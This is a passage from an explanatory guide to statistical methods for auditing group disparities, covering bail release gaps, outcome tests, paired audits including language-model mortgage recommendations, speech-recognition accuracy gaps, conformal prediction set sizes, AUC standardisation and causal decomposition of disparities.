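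(1 − μ) / (1 − μ<sub>r</sub>) if no misconduct followed, and μ / μ<sub>r</sub> if it did.

The weighted release rate for each race is the sum of the released defendants' weights divided by the number of defendants of that race. The adjusted gap is the difference between the two rates.

To see how the weights work in the loan example, suppose the lender approves every applicant with low debt and none with high debt. Suppose also that in both groups, 90% of low-debt applicants and 50% of high-debt applicants would repay.

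| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 72% | 36% |
| Approved and defaulted | 8% | 4% |
| All approved | 80% | 40% |
| Would repay if everyone were approved | 82% | 66% |

With groups of equal size, 74% of all applicants would repay. A's weighted approval rate is 72 × 74/82 + 8 × 26/18 = 76.5%, and B's is 36 × 74/66 + 4 × 26/34 = 43.4%. The adjusted gap is 33 points, compared with a crude gap of 40.

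The bottom row of the table is the number that an ordinary lender doesn't have. In New York, the way courts assign judges makes it possible to estimate. Judges work rotating shifts, so which judge a defendant faces at a given court and time is close to random, and some judges release many more people than others. The estimate takes three steps:

1. For each judge, and separately for White and Black defendants, calculate the share released and the misconduct rate among those released.
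2. For each race, fit a line or curve through the judges' results.
3. Extend it to a judge who releases everyone. The misconduct rate at that point is μ<sub>r</sub>.

For example, if the misconduct rate is 20% among people released by judges who release 80%, and 23% among people released by judges who release 90%, extending a straight line through these points gives 26% at a release rate of 100%.

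Arnold and colleagues applied this to 595,186 cases before 268 judges between 2008 and 2013:

| Comparison | White release rate minus Black release rate |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.2 points |
| Same court and time | 6.8 points |
| Also the same criminal history, charge and other recorded details | 5.2 points |
| Same court and time, equal misconduct potential | 4.2 points |

By the researchers' most conservative estimate, 62% of the 6.8-point gap, or 4.2 points, remains between defendants with equal misconduct potential. The usual regression gives 5.2 points, which overstates the disparity because the regression misses some differences in risk. With the New York police frisks, the usual regression understated the disparity, so an auditor can't assume that an ordinary adjusted gap is a lower or an upper bound. If the researchers also adjust for criminal history and charge, the disparity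 in their estimate falls from 4.2 to 3.5 points, because some of it arises through those factors.

The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need a record of everything the judge saw. It relies instead on extending the line, and the results held up when the researchers tried different curves and definitions of misconduct. They also tested a version that counts only missed court dates, because New York law directs judges to consider nothing else. New arrests are also a doubtful measure of misconduct, since they depend partly on where the police look. An algorithm with one fixed threshold offers no comparable variation, so its auditor would need another source, such as a random sample of applicants approved regardless of their scores.

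A large adjusted gap does not show that judges treated equally risky defendants differently. In the loan example, the lender judged everyone by debt, and debt predicted repayment equally well in both groups. Risk-adjusted regression, which compares people at equal predicted risk, would give a gap of zero. The 33-point gap arises because many of B's applicants who would have repaid had high debts, and the lender could not tell them from those who would have defaulted. Arnold and colleagues deliberately count this gap as discrimination. Their definition includes *statistical discrimination*, in which a decision-maker relies on accurate predictions that differ by group. The two methods differ mainly in whether they hold a lender or a judge responsible for what they could not have known. Using a further model of the judges' behaviour, Arnold and colleagues found both statistical discrimination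 and racial bias.

### Outcome tests and infra-marginality

Under Becker's outcome test, a higher repayment rate among a group's approved applicants is a sign that the group faced a higher standard. The test can indicate discrimination where there is none, miss real discrimination, or get its direction wrong.

Suppose a lender approves A's applicants if their chance of repaying is at least 55%, but requires at least 70% for B's. A tenth of A's applicants have a 60% chance and the rest have 95%, so the lender approves them all and 91.5% repay. Half of B's applicants have a 65% chance and half have 75%, so the lender approves only the second half, and 75% of those repay. B's approved borrowers repay less often than A's, so the test suggests that the lender favours B, even though the lender refuses B applicants with a 65% chance and approves A applicants with a 60% chance.

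In the bail data, judges released Black defendants less often than White defendants with equal misconduct potential. Taken at face value, the outcome test would suggest that judges were too lenient with Black defendants, because released Black defendants were 6.6 percentage points more likely than released White defendants to miss court or be arrested again.

The cause in both cases is infra-marginality, and the remedy is to compare only people close to the threshold. In the loan example, the riskiest approved applicants have a 60% chance of repaying in A and 75% in B, which shows that B faces the stricter standard. When judges are assigned at random, researchers can study the extra people that a slightly more lenient judge releases. Such a test can detect prejudice and false stereotypes, but not statistical discrimination based on accurate predictions. It also doesn't measure how many people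 the bias affects.

Bhutta and colleagues point out another problem, which arises with mortgage data. The test should compare the profit on each loan, but researchers usually have data only on defaults. A default may cost the lender little when the government insures the loan, and early repayment can also reduce the lender's profit, so equal default rates across groups don't imply that the lender held them to equal standards.

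### Paired audits, from CVs to language models

Researchers can also audit hiring with invented applicants. In a *paired audit*, they send employers equivalent CVs under names that suggest different races or genders. The covariates are the same by design, so the explained part is zero and the crude gap needs no adjustment. The reference mix is the mix of invented applicants, which may not resemble the people who actually apply.

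This method works well for recommender systems. Bied and colleagues cite a study of Chinese job boards by Shuo Zhang and Peter Kuhn, which found that some profiles received different recommendations depending on whether they were marked as male or female. The method can't be used for bail hearings, because researchers can't send invented defendants before a judge.

A paired audit measures only the effect of the characteristic that the researchers vary. Pairs of applications to Duke Power that differed only in the applicant's race would not have revealed the harm done by its diploma rule. An audit that changed Uber drivers' names could have tested whether riders cancelled on women more often, but it would have missed the effects of experience, speed and location, which accounted for the whole pay gap.

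Language models have made paired audits much easier, because an auditor can submit the same application thousands of times and change one word. Bowen, Price and colleagues took real applications from the federal mortgage data, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked leading commercial models whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than otherwise identical White applicants, and charging them higher rates. The gaps appeared in several generations of models from three companies and were largest for applicants with low credit scores and for risky loans, according to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*.

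Because the gaps vary in this way, the average gap depends on the reference mix even when the pairs are perfectly matched. If a model's gap were 2 points for applicants with low debt and 10 points for those with high debt, the average would be 3.6 points over A's mix in the loan example and 6.8 points over B's. An auditor who wants to know how much Black applicants would lose should therefore draw the test applications from Black applicants' real files.

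Bowen and colleagues also found that telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and significantly reduced the gap in interest rates. The human decisions in older audits could not be changed so easily. But because instructions can change the result, it applies only to the model and instructions tested, and an auditor has to repeat the test whenever a lender changes either one. Developers have since replaced the models in this study, so its figures don't describe current ones.

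A lender could also delete race from the application. A paired audit that varies only the stated race would then find no gap, even if the model inferred race from a name or an address, or used a factor that disadvantages Black applicants without predicting repayment. Finding those disparities requires data on real applicants, who differ in other ways too, so the comparison has to adjust for covariates or for risk.

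## Auditing differences in accuracy between groups

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong in clear recordings and 20% in noisy ones, whoever is speaking. In group A, 80% of the recordings are clear, and in group B only 40% are. The error rates are then

A: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8%

B: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14%.

The crude gap of 6 points comes entirely from the mix of recordings, so the unexplained part is zero over any reference mix. *Noise* is a "prediction error modifier", the term *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) uses for a covariate associated with the size of a model's errors.

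A worse recogniser might get 10% of words wrong in clear recordings and 40% in noisy ones. The two groups' error rates would then be 16% and 28%, so the gap would double to 12 points, but the unexplained part would still be zero. Adjustment can show that a recogniser works equally well for both groups in the same conditions, but not that it works well for either group.

The developer may be able to reduce even a fully explained gap. If the first recogniser's error rate on noisy recordings fell from 20% to 10%, the gap would shrink from 6 points to 2, although B's recordings would be as noisy as before. It therefore helps to report the adjusted gap together with the error rate in each cell and, if possible, the error rates of other systems or human transcribers on the same recordings.

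### Matched speech samples

In a 2020 study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, and matched the samples by the speakers' age and gender. Matching gives both groups the same mix of these covariates without weighting. On average, the systems got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong and 19% of white speakers' words, according to Stanford News (2020).

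The average doesn't show how often the systems failed badly. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that a system got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of Black speakers' samples and fewer than 2% of white speakers'. The samples were about 15 seconds long on average.

The researchers then tested whether the gap arose because Black and white speakers used different words. It was just as large when they said identical phrases. Slides from the University of Washington describe a second check, using *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in a sentence. Perplexity was lower for the Black speakers' English, so their wording should have been easier to predict. Both checks suggest that the systems had trouble with how the words sounded.

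Accent and dialect are the most likely reason, since the disparity was larger for speakers who made heavier use of African American Vernacular English. But the Black and white speakers came from different collections of interviews, recorded in different cities, so microphones and background noise may also have contributed, and comparing identical phrases doesn't rule that out.

An auditor could also adjust for dialect, which would probably shrink the gap. For most purposes this would be included-variable bias, because the complaint is that the systems work badly for people who speak the dialect. Adjusting for recording noise is easier to defend, unless one group's recordings are noisier because of equipment the developer supplied.

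Later researchers applied similar designs to other voice systems. *Exploring racial and gender disparities in voice biometrics* used matched audio to test a 2021 Microsoft service that identifies who is speaking. It was right 78% of the time for White speakers, 70% for Latino speakers, 66% for Black speakers and 61% for Asian speakers. The service could handle only 24 users, and the standard deviations for the first three groups were 8 to 10 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, examined how well speech recognisers transcribe Black and White patients talking to nurses at home. Companies have replaced the systems tested in 2020, so the 35% and 19% figures don't describe current systems.

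### Comparing accuracy where the groups overlap

Matching works when an auditor can choose comparable samples. With existing data, one group may include many people who are rare in the other. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by making the comparison over a *shared distribution*, a mix that contains only people found in both groups. If s(x) is the shared mix and m(x) is now a group's error rate at covariate value x, the gap has three parts:

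B's error rate − A's error rate =

Σ [s(x) − p<sub>A</sub>(x)] · m<sub>A</sub>(x)

\+ Σ s(x) · [m<sub>B</sub>(x) − m<sub>A</sub>(x)]

\+ Σ [p<sub>B</sub>(x) − s(x)] · m<sub>B</sub>(x).

The first term is the change in A's error rate when we move from A's mix to the shared mix. The middle term is the unexplained part, averaged over the shared mix. The last term is the change in B's error rate when we move from the shared mix to B's.

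Cai and colleagues make s(x) proportional to

p<sub>A</sub>(x) · p<sub>B</sub>(x) / [p<sub>A</sub>(x) + p<sub>B</sub>(x)],

which is small wherever either group is rare. For the recordings, this gives a mix that is 64% clear and 36% noisy, with an error rate of 10.4% for both groups. The three terms are 10.4 − 8 = 2.4 points, zero, and 14 − 10.4 = 3.6 points. If the recogniser instead made 2 points more errors for B in both conditions, the gap would be 8 points and the terms 2.4, 2 and 3.6.

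To estimate the terms from data with many covariates, the analyst trains a classifier to estimate propensity scores. Let π(x) be the probability of belonging to B, and α B's share of the data. Members of A then get the weight

π(x) / [(1 − α) · π(x) + α · (1 − π(x))],

and members of B get the same expression with 1 − π(x) on top. When the groups are equally large, these are the overlap weights described earlier. When they aren't, the correction for α keeps the shared mix the same, whereas ordinary overlap weights would change it.

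Cai and colleagues mainly had in mind models that perform worse in a new place than where they were trained. They tested the method on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. In each case they built a particular problem into the data and checked whether the method found it. The table divides the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

| Training data and test population | From A's mix to the shared mix | Same covariates, different error rates | From the shared mix to B's mix |
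|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education; tested in Maryland | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) |
| Only people up to 25; tested on all ages | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) |
| Too many people up to 25; tested on all ages | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) |

Here A is the training population and B is the test population. In the first case, the researchers had removed education from the records. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, so people with the same remaining covariates had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers put education back, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

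In the other two cases, the method correctly attributed the loss to the mix. Cai and colleagues suggest collecting new data on unfamiliar people when the last term is large, and that reweighting the existing data may be enough when the first term is large. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73% in the second case, and reweighting raised it from 69% to 80% in the third. But the last term was the largest in both cases, so its size didn't clearly indicate which remedy to use. They acknowledge that the division between the first and last terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The division between the mix and the middle term is more informative.

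The method needs some overlap between the groups and a measure of error that is an average over people. Feng and colleagues' method, covered earlier, also ranks the variables behind each kind of difference.

### Adjusting for covariates, true outcomes or scores

Auditors often calculate a model's accuracy separately for each group and treat any difference as a sign of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is unreliable, because even the best possible model usually has different accuracy for different groups.

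Suppose a model correctly gives each borrower either a 5% or a 40% chance of default, and the lender predicts that all of them will repay because both chances are below 50%. The lender is then wrong about 5% of the lower-risk borrowers and 40% of the higher-risk ones. A group with a larger share of higher-risk borrowers therefore has a higher error rate, and no model with the same information could do better. The lender could equalise the error rates only by making worse predictions for the other group.

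Pfohl and colleagues therefore compare each group with the whole population, reweighted to resemble that group. For a group a, their statistic is

T<sub>a</sub> = average error in group a − weighted average error in the whole population.

Each person's weight is the probability of belonging to group a, given the covariates the auditor adjusts for. As with overlap weights, no weight can exceed 1. In the first speech example, weighting all the recordings to resemble B's gives an error rate of 14%, the same as B's own, so T<sub>B</sub> is zero.

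The statistic works well as a test of whether a gap remains, but it understates the size of the gap because the whole population includes B, so the method partly compares B with itself. If the recogniser's error rate is 2 points higher for B in both conditions, and the groups are equally large, T<sub>B</sub> is 0.8 points. If B supplied 90% of the recordings, T<sub>B</sub> would be 0.2 points. Neumark's pooled coefficients understate a gap for the same reason. An auditor measuring the size of a gap should compare the groups with each other.

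The auditor can adjust for the covariates, the true outcomes, or the model's scores (its predicted probabilities). Pfohl and colleagues work out when each adjustment removes the gap in accuracy between groups.

Adjusting for covariates removes the gap in accuracy if the model doesn't use group membership and people with the same covariates have the same chance of the outcome in both groups. The model then makes the same predictions for people with the same covariates, whichever group they are in, and those predictions are wrong equally often. The speech example is one such case.

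**True outcomes.** In diagnosis, the outcome often causes the covariates, as when a disease causes symptoms. Suppose 10% of A and 50% of B have a disease that produces the same symptoms in both groups. A test based on the symptoms is positive for 80% of people with the disease and negative for 90% of people without it. Its error rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11% for A and 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% for B. The gap arises only because the disease is more common in B, and it disappears if we compare the groups separately among people with the disease and people without it.

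Adjusting for the test result, which summarises the symptoms, would mislead here:

| Share of results that are wrong | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 53% | 11% |
| Negative results | 2% | 18% |

The test has the same sensitivity and the same specificity in groups A and B. Because the disease is more common in B, a positive result is more often right in B and a negative result is more often right in A. B's adjusted error rate is 6 points higher than A's when we standardise over A's mix of test results, but 10 points lower when we standardise over B's.

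A model is *calibrated* for a group if, among members with a score of 30%, the outcome occurs in 30% of cases, and likewise for every other score. If a model is calibrated for both groups, people with the same score have the same chance of an error, so adjusting for the scores removes the gap in accuracy. The best possible model that uses both the covariates and group membership is always calibrated for both groups.

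| How the groups differ | Adjustment that removes the gap for any model that doesn't use group | Adjustment that removes it for the best possible model using covariates and group |
|---|---|---|
| Only in their covariate mix | Covariates | Covariates or scores |
| Only in how common the outcome is, where the outcome causes the covariates | True outcomes | Scores |
| In other ways | None is guaranteed to | Scores |

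To choose between adjusting for covariates and adjusting for true outcomes, the auditor needs to know something about how the data arise. Adjusting for true outcomes also requires correct records of them. If doctors often miss the disease in group B, the sick people they missed are recorded as healthy, and the test appears to make errors when it detects them.

### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked these results on artificial data. For each way groups can differ, they generated 70,000 records, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. After they adjusted several performance measures, the gaps between groups generally disappeared where the theory predicted.

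The one exception was that adjusting for the covariates removed the gap, whatever its cause, when they predicted group membership almost perfectly. The weights for group B then fall almost entirely on members of B, so the method compares B with itself. An auditor who adjusts for something as detailed as a whole recording or medical image could therefore easily get a gap of zero. Checking how accurately the covariates predict group membership would reveal the problem.

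The researchers then used census records from California, grouped by race and ethnicity. One set of models predicted whether each of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. Another predicted whether each of about 730,000 people with low incomes had public health insurance.

The covariates explained much of the difference in accuracy between groups when the model predicted income, and adding race and ethnicity improved its predictions only slightly. But they generally didn't explain the differences for insurance, where adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded age, schooling, income and other covariates therefore seem to have had different chances of public insurance depending on their group, though the records can't show why.

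The smallest group in the income data combined Native Americans and Pacific Islanders and had 8,910 people. A model that ignored race and ethnicity gave them miscalibrated scores. Adding group membership as a covariate didn't correct this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group badly because the group was so small.

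They computed their confidence intervals by resampling the test data many times with the weights held fixed, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty in estimating the weights.

### Biased samples and poor models

All these adjustments assume that the records represent the people the model will be used for. Suppose 20% of both groups have a disease. A hospital's records include 80% of the healthy people in each group, 50% of the sick people in A, and only 25% of the sick people in B. The disease rate in the records is then

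A: 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 13.5%

B: 0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 7.2%.

A model that includes group membership as an input and fits these records perfectly would predict about half as much risk for B as for A, although the true risks are equal. An auditor using the same records would find the model calibrated for both groups. The auditor could detect the error only with outside information, such as a survey that tests people at random.

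A biased sample can make scores mean different things for different groups when inclusion depends on the outcome together with group membership or the covariates. If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong but remain comparable between groups. If it depends only on the covariates or on group membership, the best possible model using both remains correct for the full population.

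The methods also don't show whether a model is bad. If the groups differ only in their covariate mix, any model that ignores group membership will pass a test that adjusts for the covariates, just as the recogniser with twice the error rate did. Adjusting for scores has a similar weakness. Suppose a lender scores A's applicants individually but gives every applicant in B the group's average chance of repaying. The scores are calibrated for both groups, but they don't distinguish B's most reliable applicants from the rest of B. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's ordinary accuracy alongside the adjusted figures.

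### The size of prediction sets

Some classifiers give a list of possible answers, called a *prediction set*, instead of a single answer. A common way to build one is *conformal prediction*:

1. On a sample with known answers, calculate how poorly each true answer fits the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
2. Find the threshold that 90% of these values fall below.
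3. For a new case, list every answer whose value is below the threshold.

The list then contains the true answer about 90% of the time, a percentage called the *coverage*. Setting a separate threshold for each group gives both groups the same coverage, but coverage can still vary widely within each group. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such lists for a model that guesses people's occupations from short biographies, aiming for 90% coverage for both men and women. Among people whose occupation was "model", the lists included the right answer for 90% of the women but only 41% of the men.

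Even with equal coverage, one group can have longer lists, which are less useful. Gao and colleagues take the length of the list as the outcome and split the gap between groups with the same identity as the loan example. Suppose the average lengths are as follows:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (20% nurses, 80% surgeons) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.84 |
| Women (80% nurses, 20% surgeons) | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.48 |

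Women have longer lists in both occupations but shorter lists overall, because more of them are nurses. Gao and colleagues call this a *reversal* and measure its *conflict strength* by multiplying the overall gap by the gap within each occupation. That gives 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.036 for nurses and 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.072 for surgeons.

They then reweighted the groups with overlap weights and counted the reversals again:

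| Task and groups | Reversals before and after | Total conflict strength before and after | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from biographies, men and women | 20 → 2 | 0.10 → 0.006 | 83% |
| Activity from time-use diaries, men and women | 36 → 10 | 0.46 → 0.003 | 98% |
| Occupation from census records, men and women | 930 → 614 | 39.7 → 1.6 | 61–70% |
| Income bracket from census records, Black and white people | 922 → 717 | 11.9 → 0.5 | 95% |

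The census figures are totals over five years. The researchers looked for reversals within each level of education at 91 levels of coverage. A single education level could therefore contribute 91 reversals a year, so the counts do not represent hundreds of separate findings.

Conflict strength fell much more than the number of reversals. In the census data on occupations, conflict strength fell by 96% and the number of reversals fell by a third. For income in 2017, conflict strength fell by 95%, but reversals rose from 182 to 202. Conflict strength multiplies two gaps, which exaggerates the change. If both gaps shrink to a fifth, their product shrinks to a twenty-fifth. After reweighting, the overall gap and the gaps within strata still often pointed in opposite directions, but they were much smaller.

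### Adjusting for a model's own outputs

Gao and colleagues calculated their weights from the model's outputs, such as its highest probabilities, the differences between them, and in most tasks its most likely answers. They deliberately left out education and the other variables that defined the strata. They argue that this compares people for whom the model produced similar outputs, and they call their analysis descriptive rather than causal.

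This choice makes small adjusted gaps almost inevitable. The length of a list depends only on the model's probabilities, the threshold and, for some scoring methods, chance. If both groups had the same threshold and the weights matched every probability, the average lengths would be equal for any model. In the census and diary tasks, the groups shared a threshold, and the weights matched the largest probabilities or summaries of them. The drop in conflict strength is therefore weak evidence that differences between the people caused the original gaps.

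Suppose a model was trained on few biographies of women and is less certain about them in every occupation. Its probabilities for women are then more spread out, and their lists are longer. Adjusting for the probabilities would remove this gap, and an auditor might conclude that the mix explained it. But that would be the mix of the model's own confidence levels, which is part of what the auditor is trying to judge. A high effective sample size wouldn't rule this out, since it shows only that the two groups' outputs overlap.

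Adjusting for scores is more useful when the outcome is an error, as in Pfohl and colleagues' tests. An error depends on both the model's output and what really happened, so if people with the same score have different error rates in the two groups, the score means different things in those groups. To find out whether similar people get equally accurate results, an auditor needs covariates measured independently of the model, such as recording quality or education.

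A test by Cai and colleagues also shows how much the choice matters. They compared two neural networks that classify land use from satellite images. One was trained in the ordinary way, and the other was trained so that its internal features would look alike for older and newer images. Both were less accurate on the newer ones. The researchers divided the loss by adjusting for each network's own features:

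| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Ordinary training | Training for similar features |
|---|---|---|
| From the mix of features (two terms) | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| From different error rates at the same features | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Total | 7.4 | 7.0 |

The special training nearly removed the part due to the mix but hardly changed the total. The images were the same for both networks, so how the total divides into parts depends on how each network represents the images as well as on how the images changed.

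### Why AUC needs different weights

Researchers often measure a model by its *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of true cases detected against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

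The AUC compares pairs of people, including pairs from different cells, so we can't standardise it by averaging the AUCs of the cells. Suppose a clinic has two types of patient, with risks of 10% and 50%, and a model gives every patient the correct risk. Patients of the same type have the same score, so the AUC within each type is 0.5, and so is any average of the two. But the model does score high-risk patients above low-risk ones, so if the clinic has equal numbers of both, the model's overall AUC is 0.74. At a clinic where only 10% of patients are high-risk, the same model has an AUC of 0.65, although it still gives every patient the correct risk.

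To standardise the AUC, we give each pair the product of its members' weights:

AUC = Σ w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub> · 1[score<sub>i</sub> > score<sub>j</sub>] / Σ w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>,

where both sums run over every pair of a person i with the outcome and a person j without it, and a tie counts as half. Weighting the second clinic to resemble the first gives high-risk patients a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and low-risk patients a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. A pair with one of each therefore counts 2.8 times, a pair of high-risk patients 25 times, and a pair of low-risk patients 0.3 times. The standardised AUC is 0.74, the same as at the first clinic.

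Because the weights multiply, errors in them can matter more than in an average. The calculation also requires knowing who had the outcome, but a hospital considering a new model may have only its patients' covariates. The usual solution is to weight patients from elsewhere to resemble the hospital's own, assuming that people with the same covariates have the same risk in both places. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that this can perform poorly when the model for the weights is not well estimated. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) instead estimates the distribution of scores in the new population separately for people with and without the outcome, and calculates the AUC from those two distributions.

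The earlier formula for combining predictions with weights corrects an average over individuals, so it also needs changing. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) applies such corrections to the rates of true detections and false alarms at many thresholds, ensures that both rates fall as the threshold rises, and calculates the area under the resulting curve (AUC). It gets standard errors from a separate estimator that targets the AUC directly, which avoids working out the uncertainty of the whole curve.

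### Case mix in clinical validation

Before a hospital relies on a prediction model, researchers usually test it on new patients, and its AUC often changes. Medical statisticians distinguish two causes. Either the new patients have a different mix of covariates (*case mix*), or the model's coefficients are wrong for them. If the cause is case mix, the model may need no repair.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, explains when to expect a model's AUC or calibration to change. Prognosis usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. If only the mix of causes differs between hospitals, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUC generally changes, as it did between the two clinics. Diagnosis usually works backwards from symptoms to the disease that caused them.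 If only the frequency of the disease differs, the AUC stays the same but the calibration changes. The test in the earlier disease example detected the same share of sick people in both groups, but a positive result meant a 47% chance of disease in A and 89% in B.

These are the first two rows of the table based on Pfohl and colleagues' results, with hospitals in place of groups. So a lower AUC for one group is weak evidence against a prognostic model, since the group's members may just have similar risks. Poor calibration is a better reason to investigate. Van Amsterdam adds that if neither the AUC nor the calibration changes, the test provides little evidence about how robust the model is, because the two settings probably didn't differ much.

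A simulation of screening, general practice and hospital care followed the predicted pattern. The evidence from real models is more limited. Van Amsterdam used a published review of cardiovascular disease models and found that, as expected, AUCs varied more between settings for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models. Real data can also mix causes and symptoms, and then neither measure is guaranteed to stay stable.

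When a model's AUC is lower in new patients, standardising it can show whether the drop comes from case mix or from coefficients that don't suit those patients. *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination* (de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues) proposes weighting by propensity scores to account for differences in case mix. If the AUC returns to its original level after weighting, case mix explains the drop. If it stays low, the coefficients are probably the problem. In an example from Debray, de Jong and colleagues' slides, *Propensity-based standardization methods for prediction model research*, differences in case mix no longer explained the variation in performance once the model had two or more predictors. The slides recommend using standardisation to decide which revisions to make first.

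*Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults within mental health and learning disability services* (2026) found that the eFall model predicted falls less accurately among working-age patients of these services (AUC 0.777) than among the older people for whom it was developed (0.825). Among the working-age patients with learning disabilities, the AUC was 0.696. The study suggests that recalibrating the model may not be enough for these patients, and that the model may need new predictors.

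That may be right, but the lower AUC alone doesn't establish it. In the example above, the AUC fell by 0.09 between the two clinics even though the model had no error, and working-age patients' risks may be more similar to one another than older people's are. Standardising to the older group's case mix would help, but the two groups don't overlap in age. The analyst would have to leave age out of the weights, so any effect of age on the AUC would remain in the adjusted figure.

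## What the unexplained part says about discrimination and its causes

The unexplained part of the loan gap is 9 points when averaged over A's mix of debts. We can use it to describe what the lender did, to forecast the gap that would remain if the groups had the same debts, or to measure discrimination. Each use requires different assumptions, even though the calculation is the same.

| Reading | Claim about the lender | What has to be true |
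|---|---|---|
| Description | It approved A's applicants more often than B's applicants with the same recorded debt, by 9 points on average. | The records are accurate, and the groups overlap. |
| Effect of an intervention | If B's applicants had A's debts, the gap would shrink from 23 points to 9. | Changing people's debts would change their chances as much as the comparison between B's applicants suggests, and the lender would keep its present rule. |
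| Measure of discrimination | It puts B's applicants at a 9-point disadvantage for no good reason. | Debt is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, and the groups don't differ in any other legitimate reason. |

Evidence that a disparity exists is much easier to find than evidence of its cause. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) quotes a National Academy of Sciences report on American policing, which noted that many studies record racial disparities but that there was often little quantitative data on whether race influences policing "in a causal sense".

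### The gap that would remain after an intervention

Suppose a charity pays off enough debts to give B's applicants the same mix of debt levels as A's. The gap would fall by less than the 14 points in the explained part. In the version of the example that also recorded income, high debt lowered an applicant's chance of approval by 20 points at each level of income, compared with 35 points in B when income was left out. The charity wouldn't change anyone's income, so the gap would fall by only 0.4 × 20 = 8 points, to 15. Income is a *confounder* here, because it affects both how much people owe and whether the lender approves them.

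Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, dealt with this problem in data on American wages. White men's log wages in their early forties were 0.41 higher than Black men's. The economist Roland Fryer had found that adjusting for scores on a military aptitude test, taken when the men were young, removed most of the gap. But Fryer's analysis left out family circumstances in childhood, which could affect both test scores and wages. Jackson and VanderWeele therefore estimated the effects of four hypothetical interventions:

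| What the intervention equalises | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood circumstances | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Test scores, among men with the same childhood circumstances | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% |
| Both | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Test scores alone | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |

The 65% in the second row is easy to misread. It is a share of the gap between men from similar families, and it ignores the lower scores that Black men had because more of them grew up poor. The last row uses a new method, which adjusts for childhood circumstances when estimating what test scores do to wages, but leaves the difference in childhood circumstances in place. In a linear model,

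gap left = gap after equalising both + r × (reduction from equalising childhood circumstances alone),

where r is the share of the effect of childhood circumstances that doesn't pass through test scores. The figures in the table correspond to an r of about a quarter.

Jackson and VanderWeele conclude that equalising test scores would be nearly as effective as equalising both. But the remaining gap of 0.14 has a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible both with no remaining gap and with one of more than 0.3. The result also depends on how they measure education. Equalising years of schooling instead of test scores would reduce the gap by only 27%. No policy sets test scores directly, so neither figure is a forecast of what a particular school reform would achieve.

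These estimates assume that the analyst has measured every confounder of the factor being equalised. An Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition can estimate the same effects under that assumption if neither group membership nor an earlier target of the intervention affects the confounders of a later target. Jackson and VanderWeele call causal readings of the explained part "highly questionable" when the analyst hasn't considered confounding.

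The sociologist Ian Lundberg calls the gap that would remain after equalising a factor, such as access to college, the *gap-closing estimand*. Lundberg (2024), in *The Gap-Closing Estimand*, points out that researchers can use it to include race, gender or class in a causal analysis without treating them as causes. An earlier version of the article, Lundberg (2020), distinguishes an intervention on a few randomly sampled people from one on the whole population. We can learn much more from data about the first. Sending everyone to college might lower the value of a degree, whereas sending one more person would not. Similarly, a lender with a fixed budget might tighten its rules if debts fell for everyone in B.

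An analyst may not want to equalise a factor such as medical treatment completely, because doctors should treat some patients more intensively than others. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) considers an intervention that gives Black patients the same distribution of treatment for high blood pressure as white patients with the same "allowable" covariates. The analyst has to decide which covariates are allowable, much as a court decides which factors are legitimate.

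### Who benefits from the treatment

It also matters who receives the treatment within each group. Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, split a gap into four parts:

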